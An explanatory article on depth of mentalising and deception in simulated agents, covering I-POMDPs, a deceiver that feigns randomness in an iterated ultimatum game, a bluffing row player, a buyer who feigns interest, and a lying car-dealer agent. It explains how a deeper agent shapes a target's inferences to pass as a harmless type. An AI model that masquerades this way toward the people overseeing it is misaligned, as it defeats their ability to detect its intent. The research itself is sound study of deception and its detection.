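# Failure to detect malicious intent at a shallow depth of mentalising

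## What does it mean to reason about another agent at a shallow depth?

Theory of mind, or mentalising, is the capacity to explain or predict what another agent does by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. People do this, and researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science build simulated agents that do it too. A shallow reasoner considers what another agent wants, while a deeper one also considers what the other agent believes about the reasoner, and further layers can follow. An agent with a fixed, shallow depth can mistake a deceiver for something harmless, because the possibilities it considers don't include the deceiver's real reasoning.

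*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simple case with the iterated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers a receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, each keeps their part, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver tries to infer which of exactly three types of sender it faces: one that makes offers at random, a self-interested one that wants to keep at least 10 percent, or a greedier one that wants to keep at least half. Self-interested senders raise their offers after a refusal, so the receiver does best to refuse them for a while, but a random sender ignores refusals, so the receiver does best to accept every offer.

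The sender in this case fits none of the three descriptions. It can simulate the receiver's whole line of reasoning, and it opens with a fairly high offer. The receiver expects self-interested senders to open near zero, so it concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender might make low offers too. Through all twelve rounds, the receiver still considered a random sender the most likely explanation, and on average the sender kept between 40 and 70 percent more than the receiver expected. The opening offer can be small. In an earlier version of the game, from *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), the calculating sender opened with between 0.1 and 0.4. The simple self-interested senders in that version choose almost without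 error and open at zero, so even an offer of 0.1 made them seem very unlikely to the receiver.

### Types, model sets and depth

The receiver weighed its evidence correctly, but its list of candidate senders was incomplete. An agent's *type* consists of the goals, abilities and beliefs that another agent may be uncertain about. An agent's *model set* contains all the types it considers possible for its opponent. The receiver's model set had three types, and the real sender's was not among them. A *nested belief* is a belief about another agent's belief, which may itself be about a belief. Nesting arises when types include beliefs, because those beliefs may be about an agent's type.

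Much of the work on this failure uses a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, set out under the name of interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. An ordinary POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world. It holds a probability for each possible state, revises those probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the best expected long-run reward. Other agents enter an ordinary POMDP only as noise in the environment. An I-POMDP adds the other agent's type to the unknown state, so that the same machinery of belief and revision applies to minds as well as to things. In the notation of Alon and colleagues, an agent of depth *k* faces the interactive state

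*is*ₖ = ⟨*s*, *θ*ₖ₋₁⟩, where *θ*ₖ₋₁ = ⟨*ψ*, *b*ₖ₋₁(*is*ₖ₋₁)⟩.

Here *s* is the state of the world and *θ* is the other agent's type. The type consists of a "persona" *ψ*, which includes the agent's utility function and the capacity of its sensors, and the agent's beliefs *b* about an interactive state one level down. The definition is recursive, so an agent with *depth of mentalising* *k*, written DoM(*k*), models others as DoM(*k*−1) agents, who in turn model others as DoM(*k*−2), and so on down to DoM(−1). A DoM(−1) agent is called *subintentional* and reacts to events without modelling anyone else's mind.

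An example of a simple trade makes the levels easier to tell apart. Omar buys coffee from Ruth, who can raise the price of whatever he seems to like. The example adapts a simulation from *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which a buyer chooses between an apple and an orange while a seller watches and then sets prices.

- DoM(−1): Omar walks three blocks for an espresso because he likes it enough to make the walk worthwhile.
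- DoM(0): Ruth thinks that Omar likes espresso, because he walked three blocks for it.
- DoM(1): Omar thinks that Ruth will take the walk as a sign that he likes espresso and will charge him more, so today he settles for the tea next door.

Ruth has a useful theory of mind even at DoM(0). *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) places even the classic false-belief test at this depth. In that test, Anne moves a ball while Sally is away, and the participant has to recognise that Sally still believes the ball is in its old place. But Ruth can't consider that Omar might choose his drink with her in mind. The ultimatum game has the same structure, with a DoM(0) receiver and a DoM(1) sender.

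"Shallow" is therefore relative. In the 2024 simulations by Alon and colleagues, the DoM(1) sender is shallow compared with a DoM(2) receiver that expects feigned randomness.

### Converting between numberings

*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) treats "higher-order theory of mind" and "depth of mentalising" as two names for the depth of recursion. The idea may be the same, but the levels are numbered differently, so "level 1" in one literature is often off by a level in another.

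Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi count *strategy levels*. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, and a level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. *MuMA-ToM* (2024), which applies the I-POMDP to social interaction between two agents, counts levels the same way. Level 0 includes only the state of the world, and level 1 adds the other agent's goal and its belief about that state. Psychologists speak of *orders*. In *Logic in the Lab*, Verbrugge (2013) defines zero-order theory of mind as reasoning about facts about the world, and order *k*+1 as modelling someone's order-*k* reasoning.

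| Depth of mentalising | What the agent represents | I-POMDP strategy level | Order in psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(−1) | The world, with other agents as part of the scenery | 0 | Zero |
| DoM(0) | What the other agent wants, or what it believes about the world | 1 | First |
| DoM(1) | What the other agent believes about someone's wants or beliefs, including the agent's own | 2 | Second |

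Both conversions add one, and both are approximate. The conversion to strategy levels is an inference from the definitions. A DoM(0) agent holds beliefs about subintentional partners, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi put any belief about a subintentional model at level 1. But their level-0 agent plans ahead under uncertainty, whereas the DoM(−1) senders in the ultimatum game only react and don't look beyond the current round. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's levels are also cumulative, so a level-2 agent can entertain both level-1 and level-0 models of its opponent. Alon and colleagues use a strict version in which each agent models only the level directly below its own, so a deep agent can misjudge a simple one just as a shallow agent misjudges a deep one. Their 2023 paper attributes the strict version to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, whose definition in fact includes the lower levels.

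Psychology's orders can be misread if it is unclear what is being counted. Verbrugge gives "Bob knows that Alice knows that he wrote a novel under pseudonym" as a second-order attribution. The order belongs to whoever makes the attribution; Bob, who thinks only about what Alice knows, needs only the first order. In the table, desires count as mental states, so Omar's thought about what Ruth thinks he likes contains two layers, a belief and a liking. Wagner and colleagues told language models to count only explicit beliefs when naming the order of a question. Under that rule, "Where does John take his dog on a walk?" is a zero-order question, even though walking a dog involves an intention, and Omar's thought about Ruth would drop from second order to first.

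### Deception, malicious intent and concealment

*Deception* is deliberately causing a false belief in a *target* for an ulterior purpose. Alon and colleagues turn this into four conditions on a deceiver's policy. The policy must earn the deceiver at least as much reward as any other policy would. For part of the interaction, the target must give a false type at least as much probability as the true one. This false belief must lead the target to act worse than it would have if it had detected the deception. Finally, the deceiver must have the greater depth of mentalising. Because this last condition makes the gap in depth part of the definition, the simulations cannot serve as evidence that deceivers reason more deeply than their targets.

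Lying is narrower than deception. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines it as uttering a sentence that one believes to be false, with the intention that someone else should believe it. The sender in the ultimatum game does not lie by this definition, because it deceives through the size of its offers and utters nothing.

Deception also differs from malice. White lies are meant kindly, and Alon and colleagues count even the DoM(0) receiver as deceptive, by their own definition, when it refuses offers so that a self-interested sender will make better ones, though few people would call that malicious. They do put the victim's "mind" in quotation marks, and the victim here, a DoM(−1) sender, has no beliefs about its partner to falsify.

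*Malicious intent* is an aim to harm the target or to profit at its expense. Wagner and colleagues use the phrase without defining it, and the simulations cover only the second kind. The calculating sender maximises its own money without wishing to hurt anybody, and the receiver loses because the sum to divide is fixed. Such games therefore provide evidence about exploitation, which applies to ill will only if an agent that wants to do harm would hide its intent in the same way.

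A shallow agent can often recognise undisguised hostility. When the DoM(0) receiver meets one of the plain self-interested senders, it identifies the sender from a first offer close to zero, then refuses until the offers stop improving. In the 2024 version, the sender reached its limit after about six rounds, and a receiver with no minimum of its own could push the greedier sender up to an even split. A shallow agent can also recognise and resist an outright enemy, provided that its model set includes an enemy who acts without regard to what the agent will infer. For example, a guard who sees a stranger forcing a lock can recognise the threat without reasoning about nested beliefs.

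The failure arises when the opponent chooses its actions for their effect on the observer's inference. Alon and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways of doing this, both familiar from poker. A player can withhold information by keeping the same face whatever the cards, or can feign confidence with a bad hand. The second is a *masquerade*, which means acting so that the target's inference settles on a harmless type in its model set. A successful masquerade leaves the target confident and wrong. Examples include feigned randomness in the ultimatum game and an intruder in a computer system behaving like a legitimate user.

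### Choosing a depth, then reasoning at it

Wagner and colleagues divide reasoning about other agents into two steps, which helps to locate where the mistake occurs. Their position paper is about language models, but they drew the scheme from cognitive science, and it applies to any agent that reasons about others. The agent first settles on a depth of mentalising (DoM), which includes deciding whether to model other minds at all. It then infers what the others believe or want, given that depth. In their notation, *X* is the problem and *Y* is the thing to find out, such as where Sally will look for the ball. The first step is the intervention do(DoM(*k*)), made in light of *X*, and the second is the inference P(*Y* | do(DoM(*k*)), *X*).

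An agent can fail at either step, and we cannot tell which from a wrong answer alone. It may have reasoned badly at a suitable depth, or reasoned well at too shallow a depth, which Wagner and colleagues call under-mentalising. Under-mentalising is the receiver's only failure in the ultimatum game. Its second step is sound Bayesian inference, and better inference over the same three candidates would not have helped it.

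Wagner and colleagues describe the first step as a decision, which an agent can revisit when new information comes in. The simulated receiver never makes this decision because its designers fixed its depth in advance, which Wagner and colleagues note is typical of formal models. An agent that could reason more deeply but has not seen the need differs from one that cannot, and this difference matters for any remedy, even if both agents accept the same bad offers.

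The deepest available setting is not always the right one. Deeper reasoning takes more time and energy, and agents in cooperative tasks can often manage with very little of it by relying on social norms or shared goals. There may be no single correct depth when opponents vary in sophistication, and Wagner and colleagues suggest that an agent should then estimate a distribution over depths. Reasoning too deeply can also lead to *over-mentalising*, which is attributing more strategic reasoning to another agent than that agent is using. For example, a person over-mentalises if they conclude that a friend who didn't wave back in the street meant to snub them, when the friend simply hadn't seen them.

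In this discussion of unsuitable depths, Wagner and colleagues write that "remaining fixed in a shallow DoM may miss malicious intent from other agents". They make the claim in one sentence, citing a 2019 paper by Sarkadi and colleagues that models deception between two agents, and do not test it. Their experiments measure whether language models can tell how many layers of belief a question involves, and in those questions nobody is trying to deceive the model.

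## Why does a shallow agent misread a deeper deceiver?

A shallow agent misreads a deeper deceiver because it can only shift belief among the types in its model set. If the deceiver's type is missing, the agent has to read the evidence as support for some other type, and a deceiver that knows the model set can choose which one.

### How the agent updates its beliefs

An agent in an I-POMDP revises its beliefs about the world and about the other agent's type in a single step. Call the agent *i* and the other agent *j*. An interactive state *is* pairs a state of the world *s* with a type *θ*ⱼ, and a prime marks the values after the latest round of actions *a*. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive the new belief *b*′ from the old belief *b*:

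*b*′(*is*′) = *β* Σᵢₛ *b*(*is*) Σₐ Pr(*a*ⱼ | *θ*ⱼ) · *T*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *O*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*, *o*ᵢ) · Σₒ *O*ⱼ(*s*′, *a*, *o*ⱼ) · *τ*(*b*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ, *o*ⱼ, *b*ⱼ′)

Agent *i* goes through every earlier combination of world and type that it thought possible, starting from the probability *b*(*is*) that it gave to each. It then multiplies in four more probabilities:

- Pr: that a *j* of this type would take the action *a*ⱼ
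- *T*ᵢ: that the two agents' actions would turn the world from *s* into *s*′
- *O*ᵢ: that *i* would then observe what it did observe, *o*ᵢ
- the final sum: that *j*'s own beliefs would change from *b*ⱼ to *b*ⱼ′, given what *j* might have observed

The constant *β* scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The final sum makes the update recursive. To revise its beliefs about *j*, agent *i* has to run *j*'s update, which may include an update that *j* attributes to *i*, and so on. In a *finitely nested* I-POMDP, the chain stops at a subintentional agent. Designers have a reason to stop it early, because the computation grows exponentially with depth. A DoM(*k*) agent that considers *M* models at each level has to solve on the order of *M*ᵏ⁺¹ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten at DoM(0) and about a thousand at DoM(2).

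Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that agents cannot use "mind control", their term for an action that directly changes another agent's model. A deceiver can therefore influence its target only through what the target observes.

In their games, Alon and colleagues remove uncertainty about the state of the world, and a DoM(−1) sender has no beliefs about its partner to keep track of. The update for a DoM(0) receiver then shrinks to Bayes' rule over the sender's persona *ψ*:

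P(*ψ* | all offers) ∝ P(latest offer | *ψ*, the receiver's last response) · P(*ψ* | earlier offers)

Since the rule only multiplies, a type that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the sender does. A type outside the model set is in the same position. The remaining probabilities must still add up to 1, so the types on the list share whatever belief the true type should have had. How they share it depends on the odds between any two of them, *A* and *B*:

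P(*A*)/P(*B*) after *n* offers = P(*A*)/P(*B*) at the start × the product, over all *n* offers, of P(offer | *A*)/P(offer | *B*)

Only relative fit matters in this formula. If both types fit the offers badly but *A* fits slightly better, the odds still move towards *A*. If that advantage persists, the odds grow exponentially with the number of offers, and the agent becomes nearly certain that the best-fitting wrong type is the true one.

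### A worked example

A simplified version of the ultimatum game, without the receiver's refusals, illustrates the size of the effect. The numbers are simple enough to check by hand and do not come from a simulation by Alon and colleagues.

Offers run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A random sender makes each of the eleven offers with probability 1/11, or 0.091. A greedy sender prefers to give little, so the probability of an offer falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) with each step up. It offers 0.1 with probability 0.233, 0.2 with probability 0.086 and 0.5 with probability 0.0043. The receiver starts out thinking the two types are equally likely.

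The real sender is greedy but disguised. It opens with 0.5, which a random sender is 21 times as likely to offer as an undisguised greedy one, so the receiver's belief in "random" jumps to 95.5 percent. From then on the sender offers 0.2. An undisguised greedy sender would offer 0.2 with probability 0.086, slightly less than the random sender's 0.091, so each stingy offer slightly raises the receiver's belief in "random", which reaches 97.7 percent after twelve rounds.

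The disguise would fail if the deceiver made too many low offers. A greedy sender is about 2.6 times as likely as a random one to offer 0.1. If the deceiver had dropped to 0.1 after its opening, the receiver would have judged "greedy" the more likely type after the fourth such offer. The deceiver needs to know how many low offers it can make, which it can work out by running the receiver's calculation itself.

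Suppose the receiver also considers a third type, "disguised greedy", with a prior probability of 1 percent. This type's pattern is to offer 0.5 first and 0.2 from then on, and it follows the pattern with probability 0.8 at each offer. The other two types each have a prior probability of 49.5 percent.

| Offers so far | Two types: random | Two types: greedy | Three types: random | Three types: greedy | Three types: disguised greedy |
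|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 81.7% | 3.8% | 14.5% |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 95.8% | 4.2% | 38.3% | 1.7% | 60.0% |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 93.0% |

Both receivers see the same offers and apply the same rule, but the two-type receiver lacks the hypothesis "disguised greedy". The offers had provided enough evidence for it by the second round. The small prior hardly matters, because each offer that follows the pattern multiplies the odds of "disguised greedy" against "random" by 8.8. Even with a prior of one in a million, "disguised greedy" would overtake "random" at the seventh offer. The two-type receiver can never reach that conclusion, because leaving the hypothesis out amounts to giving it a prior of zero.

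The added type did not require the receiver to reason more deeply. "Disguised greedy" is a fixed pattern of behaviour with no beliefs about anyone, so a DoM(0) receiver can treat it as another DoM(−1) type. The general framework also allows such patterns. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define a model of another agent as any computable rule that maps what that agent has observed to what it does next. They give the finite-state controller, a simple machine that steps through a fixed set of states, as an example of a subintentional model.

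But the fix stops working once the deceiver adapts. Suppose "disguised greedy" spreads its leftover probability evenly, making each of the ten offers outside its pattern with probability 0.02. A deceiver that knows this can open at 0.4 and then alternate between 0.3 and 0.1. The receiver's belief in "disguised greedy" falls below half a percent after the first offer and keeps falling, while its belief in "random" never drops below 88 percent. Over twelve rounds this sender gives away 2.7 units, the same as with the original pattern.

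### Can an agent model one deeper than itself?

If the receiver added the new pattern to its list, the sender could find another. To stay ahead, the receiver would have to work out how the sender will respond to the receiver's inference, which a DoM(0) agent cannot do. Researchers often state the general rule that an agent cannot correctly model another agent that reasons more deeply than it does.

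Researchers differ in how strongly they state that shallow agents misread deeper ones. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi wrote only that agents of limited depth "could fail to predict the strategy of a more sophisticated opponent". Alon, Barnby and colleagues went further in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper. Reviewing previous work, they called it impossible to make "generally correct inferences" about deeper agents. The published version drops the word "generally", and both versions describe shallow agents as "doomed to be manipulated". Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) makes a narrower claim about the I-POMDP, that it cannot model an opponent with a higher level of theory of mind.

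A strict hierarchy is constructed so that an agent cannot model a deeper agent. The model set of a DoM(*k*) agent contains only DoM(*k*−1) agents, so it cannot include a DoM(*k*+1) agent. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* likewise assumes, as a property of its models, that nobody can attribute to others an order of theory of mind as high as their own. This restriction is reasonable for a limited reasoner, but it is assumed rather than proved.

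The argument from self-reference is meant to show that the depth of mentalising would be limited even if modellers did not assume a limit. Suppose two agents each want to choose the best response to the other. The first has to predict the second, whose choice depends on its prediction of the first, so the first agent's model of the second must contain a model of the first. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes how the two would enter an infinite loop if each ran the other's computation to see the result. Perfect prediction would also lead to contradictions. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both want to win cannot both predict each other better than chance, because each would change their move in response to the prediction.

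Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi liken the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which concern what formal systems and programs cannot establish about themselves. They credit Binmore with the observation, and Nachbar and Zame with the proof, that an agent whose behaviour a computer could calculate may act suboptimally when it interacts with others. The proof concerns optimal play in general and does not imply that a shallow agent must misread every deeper agent it meets. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add that convergence results by Kalai and Lehrer suggest that agents can get close to optimal play, but leave open whether those results apply to I-POMDPs.

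An agent can also model an equal, despite the self-reference involved. The relevant condition, which game theorists call a *grain of truth*, is that each player gives some probability to the way the other really behaves. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, offers a way to meet it. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering at random where necessary. For example, if a program asks whether it will output 1 and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers, the oracle answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

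*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses such an oracle to construct a class of environments that includes other Bayesian agents "of equal power" reasoning over the same class. Each agent's model set therefore includes the other's real behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar result for agents that predict themselves as part of their universe.

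These constructions show that an agent can sometimes model its equal, but they offer little to the receiver in the ultimatum game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate their answers with guesses that eventually settle. The whole approach relies on all players using the same oracle, an assumption that is hard to justify, according to the paper. A solution for equals also does not enable a DoM(0) agent to reason like a DoM(1) agent.

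The evidence supports the weaker version of the rule, that a shallow agent cannot count on reading deeper agents correctly. A deeper agent that wants to mislead can adapt to whatever is on the shallow agent's list. The shallow agent can still read deeper agents correctly in particular cases. Alon and colleagues note that in a cooperative game, a deeper agent has no reason to hide or falsify information and may use its understanding of its partner to reveal something useful.

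### The undefended ultimatum game

The twelve-round game described in the previous section lets the deceiver exploit all this with exact knowledge of its target. The plain self-interested senders earn 1 − *a* − *ψ* when the receiver accepts an offer *a*, where the threshold *ψ* is their minimum share, 0.1 or 0.5. They choose offers by the SoftMax rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

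P(*a*) ∝ exp(utility of *a* / 0.1)

Each extra tenth offered costs the sender 0.1, which divides the probability of the offer by *e*, as in the worked example. The threshold subtracts the same amount from the sender's payoff for every offer, so it doesn't affect the opening offer, and the receiver can tell the two thresholds apart only later. A plain sender treats a refused offer as its new minimum and an accepted offer as its new maximum, so accepting early keeps every later offer low.

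The DoM(1) sender chooses an unusually safe disguise by imitating a random sender. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of twelve offers, so even a very stingy sequence is no less likely than any other.

The DoM(1) sender knows in advance what each offer will achieve. Its own belief update contains the receiver's, so it can simulate the receiver's next belief and response before it commits to an offer, and it searches ahead through all the remaining rounds. Alon and colleagues split the value of a change in the sender's policy into an immediate effect on the current round and a gradual effect on later ones. The gradual effect runs through the receiver's mind and has three factors:

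(change in the receiver's belief per change in the sender's policy) × (change in the receiver's policy per change in its belief) × (change in the sender's future reward per change in the receiver's policy)

The sender takes an immediate loss on the high opening offer, but the gradual effect makes up for it. If any of the factors is zero, for instance because offers do not change the receiver's beliefs, the sender gains nothing by trying to manipulate those beliefs.

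### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues' four conditions for a deceptive policy have formal versions, and the ultimatum game shows how much each one establishes. The first, *incentive compatibility*, requires *V*(*π*†) ≥ *V*(*π*) for every other policy *π*, where *π*† is the deceptive policy and *V* is expected long-run reward. The simulated sender meets this condition more or less automatically, because its search looks for the policy with the highest reward and has no separate goal of deceiving.

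*Epistemic manipulation* requires that, for some set of rounds, the target gives a false type *θ*★ at least as much probability as the deceiver's true type *θ*†:

P(*θ*★ | history) ≥ P(*θ*† | history)

Taken literally, this test is too easy to satisfy. If the true type is outside the receiver's model set, its probability is zero and every false type passes the test in every round, even without deception. Alon and colleagues therefore apply the test to the persona alone, leaving out the deceiver's beliefs. The receiver's model set includes both thresholds, so it could have settled on the right one, but it settled on "random".

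A deceiver can also plant false nested beliefs in targets that mentalise more deeply. A foe might persuade its target both that it is friendly and that it regards the target as a friend.

*Behavioural causality* requires that the false belief harm the target. The measure is regret, the difference between what the target earned and what it would have earned with enough depth to see through the bluff. A DoM(0) receiver cannot compute this, because it would need the judgement of a DoM(2) receiver. Alon and colleagues substitute a quantity that it can compute:

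estimated regret = reward received − reward expected under the target's current beliefs

The sender's gains of 40 percent (at a threshold of 0.1) and 70 percent (at 0.5) come from this substitute. They are measured against what the receiver expects when it already holds a false belief, and a receiver that takes the offers for random expects about half of the money. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing from giving away half, so it would not have done so for twelve rounds even if the receiver had understood it perfectly. At least for that sender, the figure probably overstates how much the receiver lost to the deception, and it is better evidence of how wrong the receiver's expectations were.

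The last condition, *cognitive dominance*, requires the deceiver to mentalise more deeply than its target. In the 2024 version by Alon and colleagues, a deceptive policy had to be at least as rewarding as any other, give the target false beliefs and cause the target to act in the deceiver's favour. Greater depth explained why the target failed to notice, but it was not part of the definition. That definition left open whether an equally shallow agent could deceive by luck or by trial and error. The 2026 paper by Alon and colleagues excludes such cases by adding cognitive dominance as a fourth condition.

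### A zero-sum game

In the ultimatum game, any behaviour could come from a random sender. A second game in the same paper has no random sender, so it helps test whether the masquerade depends on one.

In each of twelve rounds, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column at the same time. The computer picks one of two payoff tables at the start, with equal probability, and uses it throughout. The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player never does. Each number in the table is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

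| Table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G*₁, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| *G*₁, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| *G*₂, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| *G*₂, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed DoM(−1) row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. In *G*₁ it expects an average of 2 from the top row and 2/3 from the bottom row, so it plays top. In *G*₂ it plays bottom for the same reason. Under the SoftMax rule with the same setting of 0.1, it would choose the worse row less than once in 600,000 moves. A DoM(0) column player can therefore be almost certain which game it is in after one move by an informed opponent. It then picks the column where it loses nothing, which is the middle in *G*₁ and the left in *G*₂.

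A DoM(1) row player exploits this confidence. When the true table is *G*₁, it opens with the bottom row, as a plain player would in *G*₂. The column player infers *G*₂ and moves to the left column, where it would lose nothing in *G*₂ but loses 4 points in *G*₁. When the true table is *G*₂, the same trick draws it to the middle column. (The paper's text swaps these two columns, but its payoff tables show that this order is correct.) On average, the deceiver earned 7 points more than the column player, compared with 8 in a round where the trick works perfectly.

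The deceiver here poses as an honest player of the other table, so a masquerade does not need a random type. It works only if the column player cannot see its own losses. Alon and colleagues reveal the payoffs only when the game is over. If the column player saw a loss of 4 after choosing left, it would know that the table was *G*₁, because choosing left never leads to a loss in *G*₂. The receiver in the ultimatum game, however, is fooled even though it sees every poor offer as it arrives.

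In the same game, a DoM(2) column player can exploit the deceiver. It expects the bluff, uses it to identify the true table and chooses the right-hand column, where the row player loses 2 per round by playing the bottom row of *G*₁. The DoM(1) row player cannot represent a column player that understands its trick. It knows that SoftMax agents sometimes make odd choices, so it attributes the unwelcome moves to noise and continues to believe that the column player is deceived. Like the random type in the ultimatum game, noise can explain any behaviour without implying intent. A DoM(1) agent can therefore misread a DoM(2) agent in the same way that a DoM(0) agent misreads a DoM(1) agent.

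### A buyer who feigns interest

In the ultimatum game, the deceiver made generous offers that it did not intend to repeat. In the earlier game by Alon and colleagues, a seller watches a buyer choose between an apple and an orange, and the buyer misleads the seller by choosing the fruit it likes less.

The game has three stages. The buyer walks to one of the fruits and eats it, gaining its value *r* minus the distance walked *d*. The seller sees the choice and the distances and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then buys one of them. To keep things simple, the values of the two fruits always sum to 10, and so do the distances and the prices. The DoM(0) seller starts with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely and updates by

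P(*r* | choice) ∝ P(choice | *r*, *d*) · P(*r*)

where P(choice | *r*, *d*) describes a DoM(−1) buyer, which picks whatever is worth most to it at the moment. A DoM(1) buyer adds up the rewards from both of its choices and runs the seller's inference and pricing to see what each first choice would lead to. Suppose the apple is worth 6 to the buyer, the orange is worth 4, and both are equally far away. Eating the orange first gives up 2 points. That is worthwhile if it persuades the seller to cut the price of the apple by more than 2. Under suitable conditions, the simulated buyers did feign interest in the fruit they wanted less in order to get the other one more cheaply.

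The seller gives some probability to every possible preference, including the buyer's real one, but it does not consider that a buyer who prefers apples might choose an orange to mislead it. Similarly, the ultimatum receiver considers that the sender may be greedy, and the column player considers both payoff tables. In each case the target allows for the deceiver's true goal but expects that goal to produce different behaviour, and so takes evidence of the goal as evidence against it. Such an agent needs a different account of how someone with a familiar goal might act, rather than a longer list of goals.

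### What the deception depends on

All three games are simulations by overlapping groups of researchers, and they show what a deceiver can do under favourable conditions. One of those conditions is that there is a harmless type worth imitating. Alon and colleagues say that the random sender makes this particular trick possible, but they expect deception wherever the deceiver would benefit from being treated as some other type. They did not simulate the game without the random type, but its rules suggest that a sender with a threshold of 0.1 could still profit by passing for one with a threshold of 0.5, because a receiver would stop pushing for more once the offers reached half, while a sender whose true threshold is 0.5 would have no tougher type to imitate.

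A deceiver must also know what its target believes at the start. In the ultimatum game, even the randomness of the receiver's choices is common knowledge, so the sender can predict its behaviour about as well as anyone could. In the worked example, if the receiver had started with only a 1 percent belief in "random", an opening offer of 0.5 would have raised it to 18 percent, and the sender would have needed a second offer of 0.5 to reach 82 percent. A sender that did not know this starting belief could easily offer too little to appear random and give itself away, or offer more than the deception was worth. Real deceivers usually have to guess, and the simulations don't measure how quickly their advantage shrinks when they guess wrong.

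The DoM(1) sender also plans through to the end of the game, while the plain senders do not. This planning matters because a sender that understood the receiver perfectly but cared only about the current round would have no reason to open with a generous offer. The simulations vary depth and planning together, so the difference between the plain senders and the deceiver cannot be attributed to depth alone.

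Finally, the target's set of models has to stay fixed. The simulated receiver never checks whether its list is complete, even when it receives far less money than it expected. In the worked example, the deceiver hands over 2.7 units in twelve rounds, while a random sender would hand over 6 on average. Bayes' rule over two types makes no use of that shortfall. An agent can still track it without knowing what kind of opponent is responsible, as the anomaly detector that Alon and colleagues tested in the same games does. Adding suspicious hypotheses to the list is riskier than it looks in the worked example. In Alon and colleagues' 2024 ultimatum game, overly cautious agents read trickery into an honest partner's behaviour and lost money as a result.

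## Does distrust make up for missing depth?

An agent that cannot follow a deceiver's reasoning could still refuse to believe what the deceiver says. This helps only if the agent knows which statements to doubt and what to believe instead. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) describe a case in which distrust leads a listener to mistake a true answer for a lie.

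Their model has two software agents. Donald, the deceiver, wants Ivan, the interrogator, to believe something that Donald considers false. In one example, Donald is a car dealer and Ivan is a possible buyer. Both accept the rule that a safe car is worth buying. Donald believes that the car is unsafe and not worth buying, but he wants Ivan to conclude that he should buy it. Ivan doesn't know whether the car is safe, but he believes that Donald knows.

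### How Donald and Ivan reason

Donald uses *Simulate ToM*, one of the agents' three procedures, to predict what Ivan will conclude from an answer. He adds the answer to the beliefs he thinks Ivan already holds and checks whether the conclusion Donald wants follows. "I should buy it" follows from "It's safe" but not from "It isn't safe". The simulation relies on a "Trust Rule", the assumption that Ivan will believe whatever Donald tells him.

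Donald then chooses an answer by *Pars Pro Toto*, Latin for "the part for the whole". He simulates each possible answer in turn. When one of them leads to the conclusion he wants, he estimates his chance of success:

estimated success = Ivan's trust × Donald's skill at reading that trust × Donald's confidence in his picture of Ivan's mind

A reckless Donald gives a deceptive answer if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious Donald does so if it is at least 0.75. If no deceptive answer reaches his threshold, he tells the truth.

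Ivan's procedure is called *Totum Ex Parte*, "the whole from the part". He asks Donald a question if he doesn't know the answer and believes that Donald does. He then compares his trust in Donald with a threshold, which is 0.25 if Ivan is credulous and 0.75 if he is sceptical. He believes the answer if his trust is high enough, and otherwise believes the opposite. Either way, he draws whatever conclusion follows from his new belief.

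Ivan therefore has a limited theory of mind. He believes that Donald knows the answer but never simulates Donald's reasons for giving it. His only protection is a trust value that Sarkadi and colleagues set in advance.

### A true answer that misleads

In the run that Sarkadi and colleagues work through, a cautious Donald meets a sceptical Ivan. Trust is 0.4, and Donald's skill and confidence are both 0.8. They present the run in logical symbols, but it is easier to follow with the car:

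1. Ivan asks whether the car is safe.
2. Donald simulates both answers and finds that only "It's safe" would make Ivan want to buy.
3. Donald estimates his chance of success at 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256. This is far below 0.75, so he doesn't risk the lie and says that the car isn't safe.
4. Ivan's trust of 0.4 is also below 0.75, so he believes the opposite. He concludes that the car is safe and that he should buy it.

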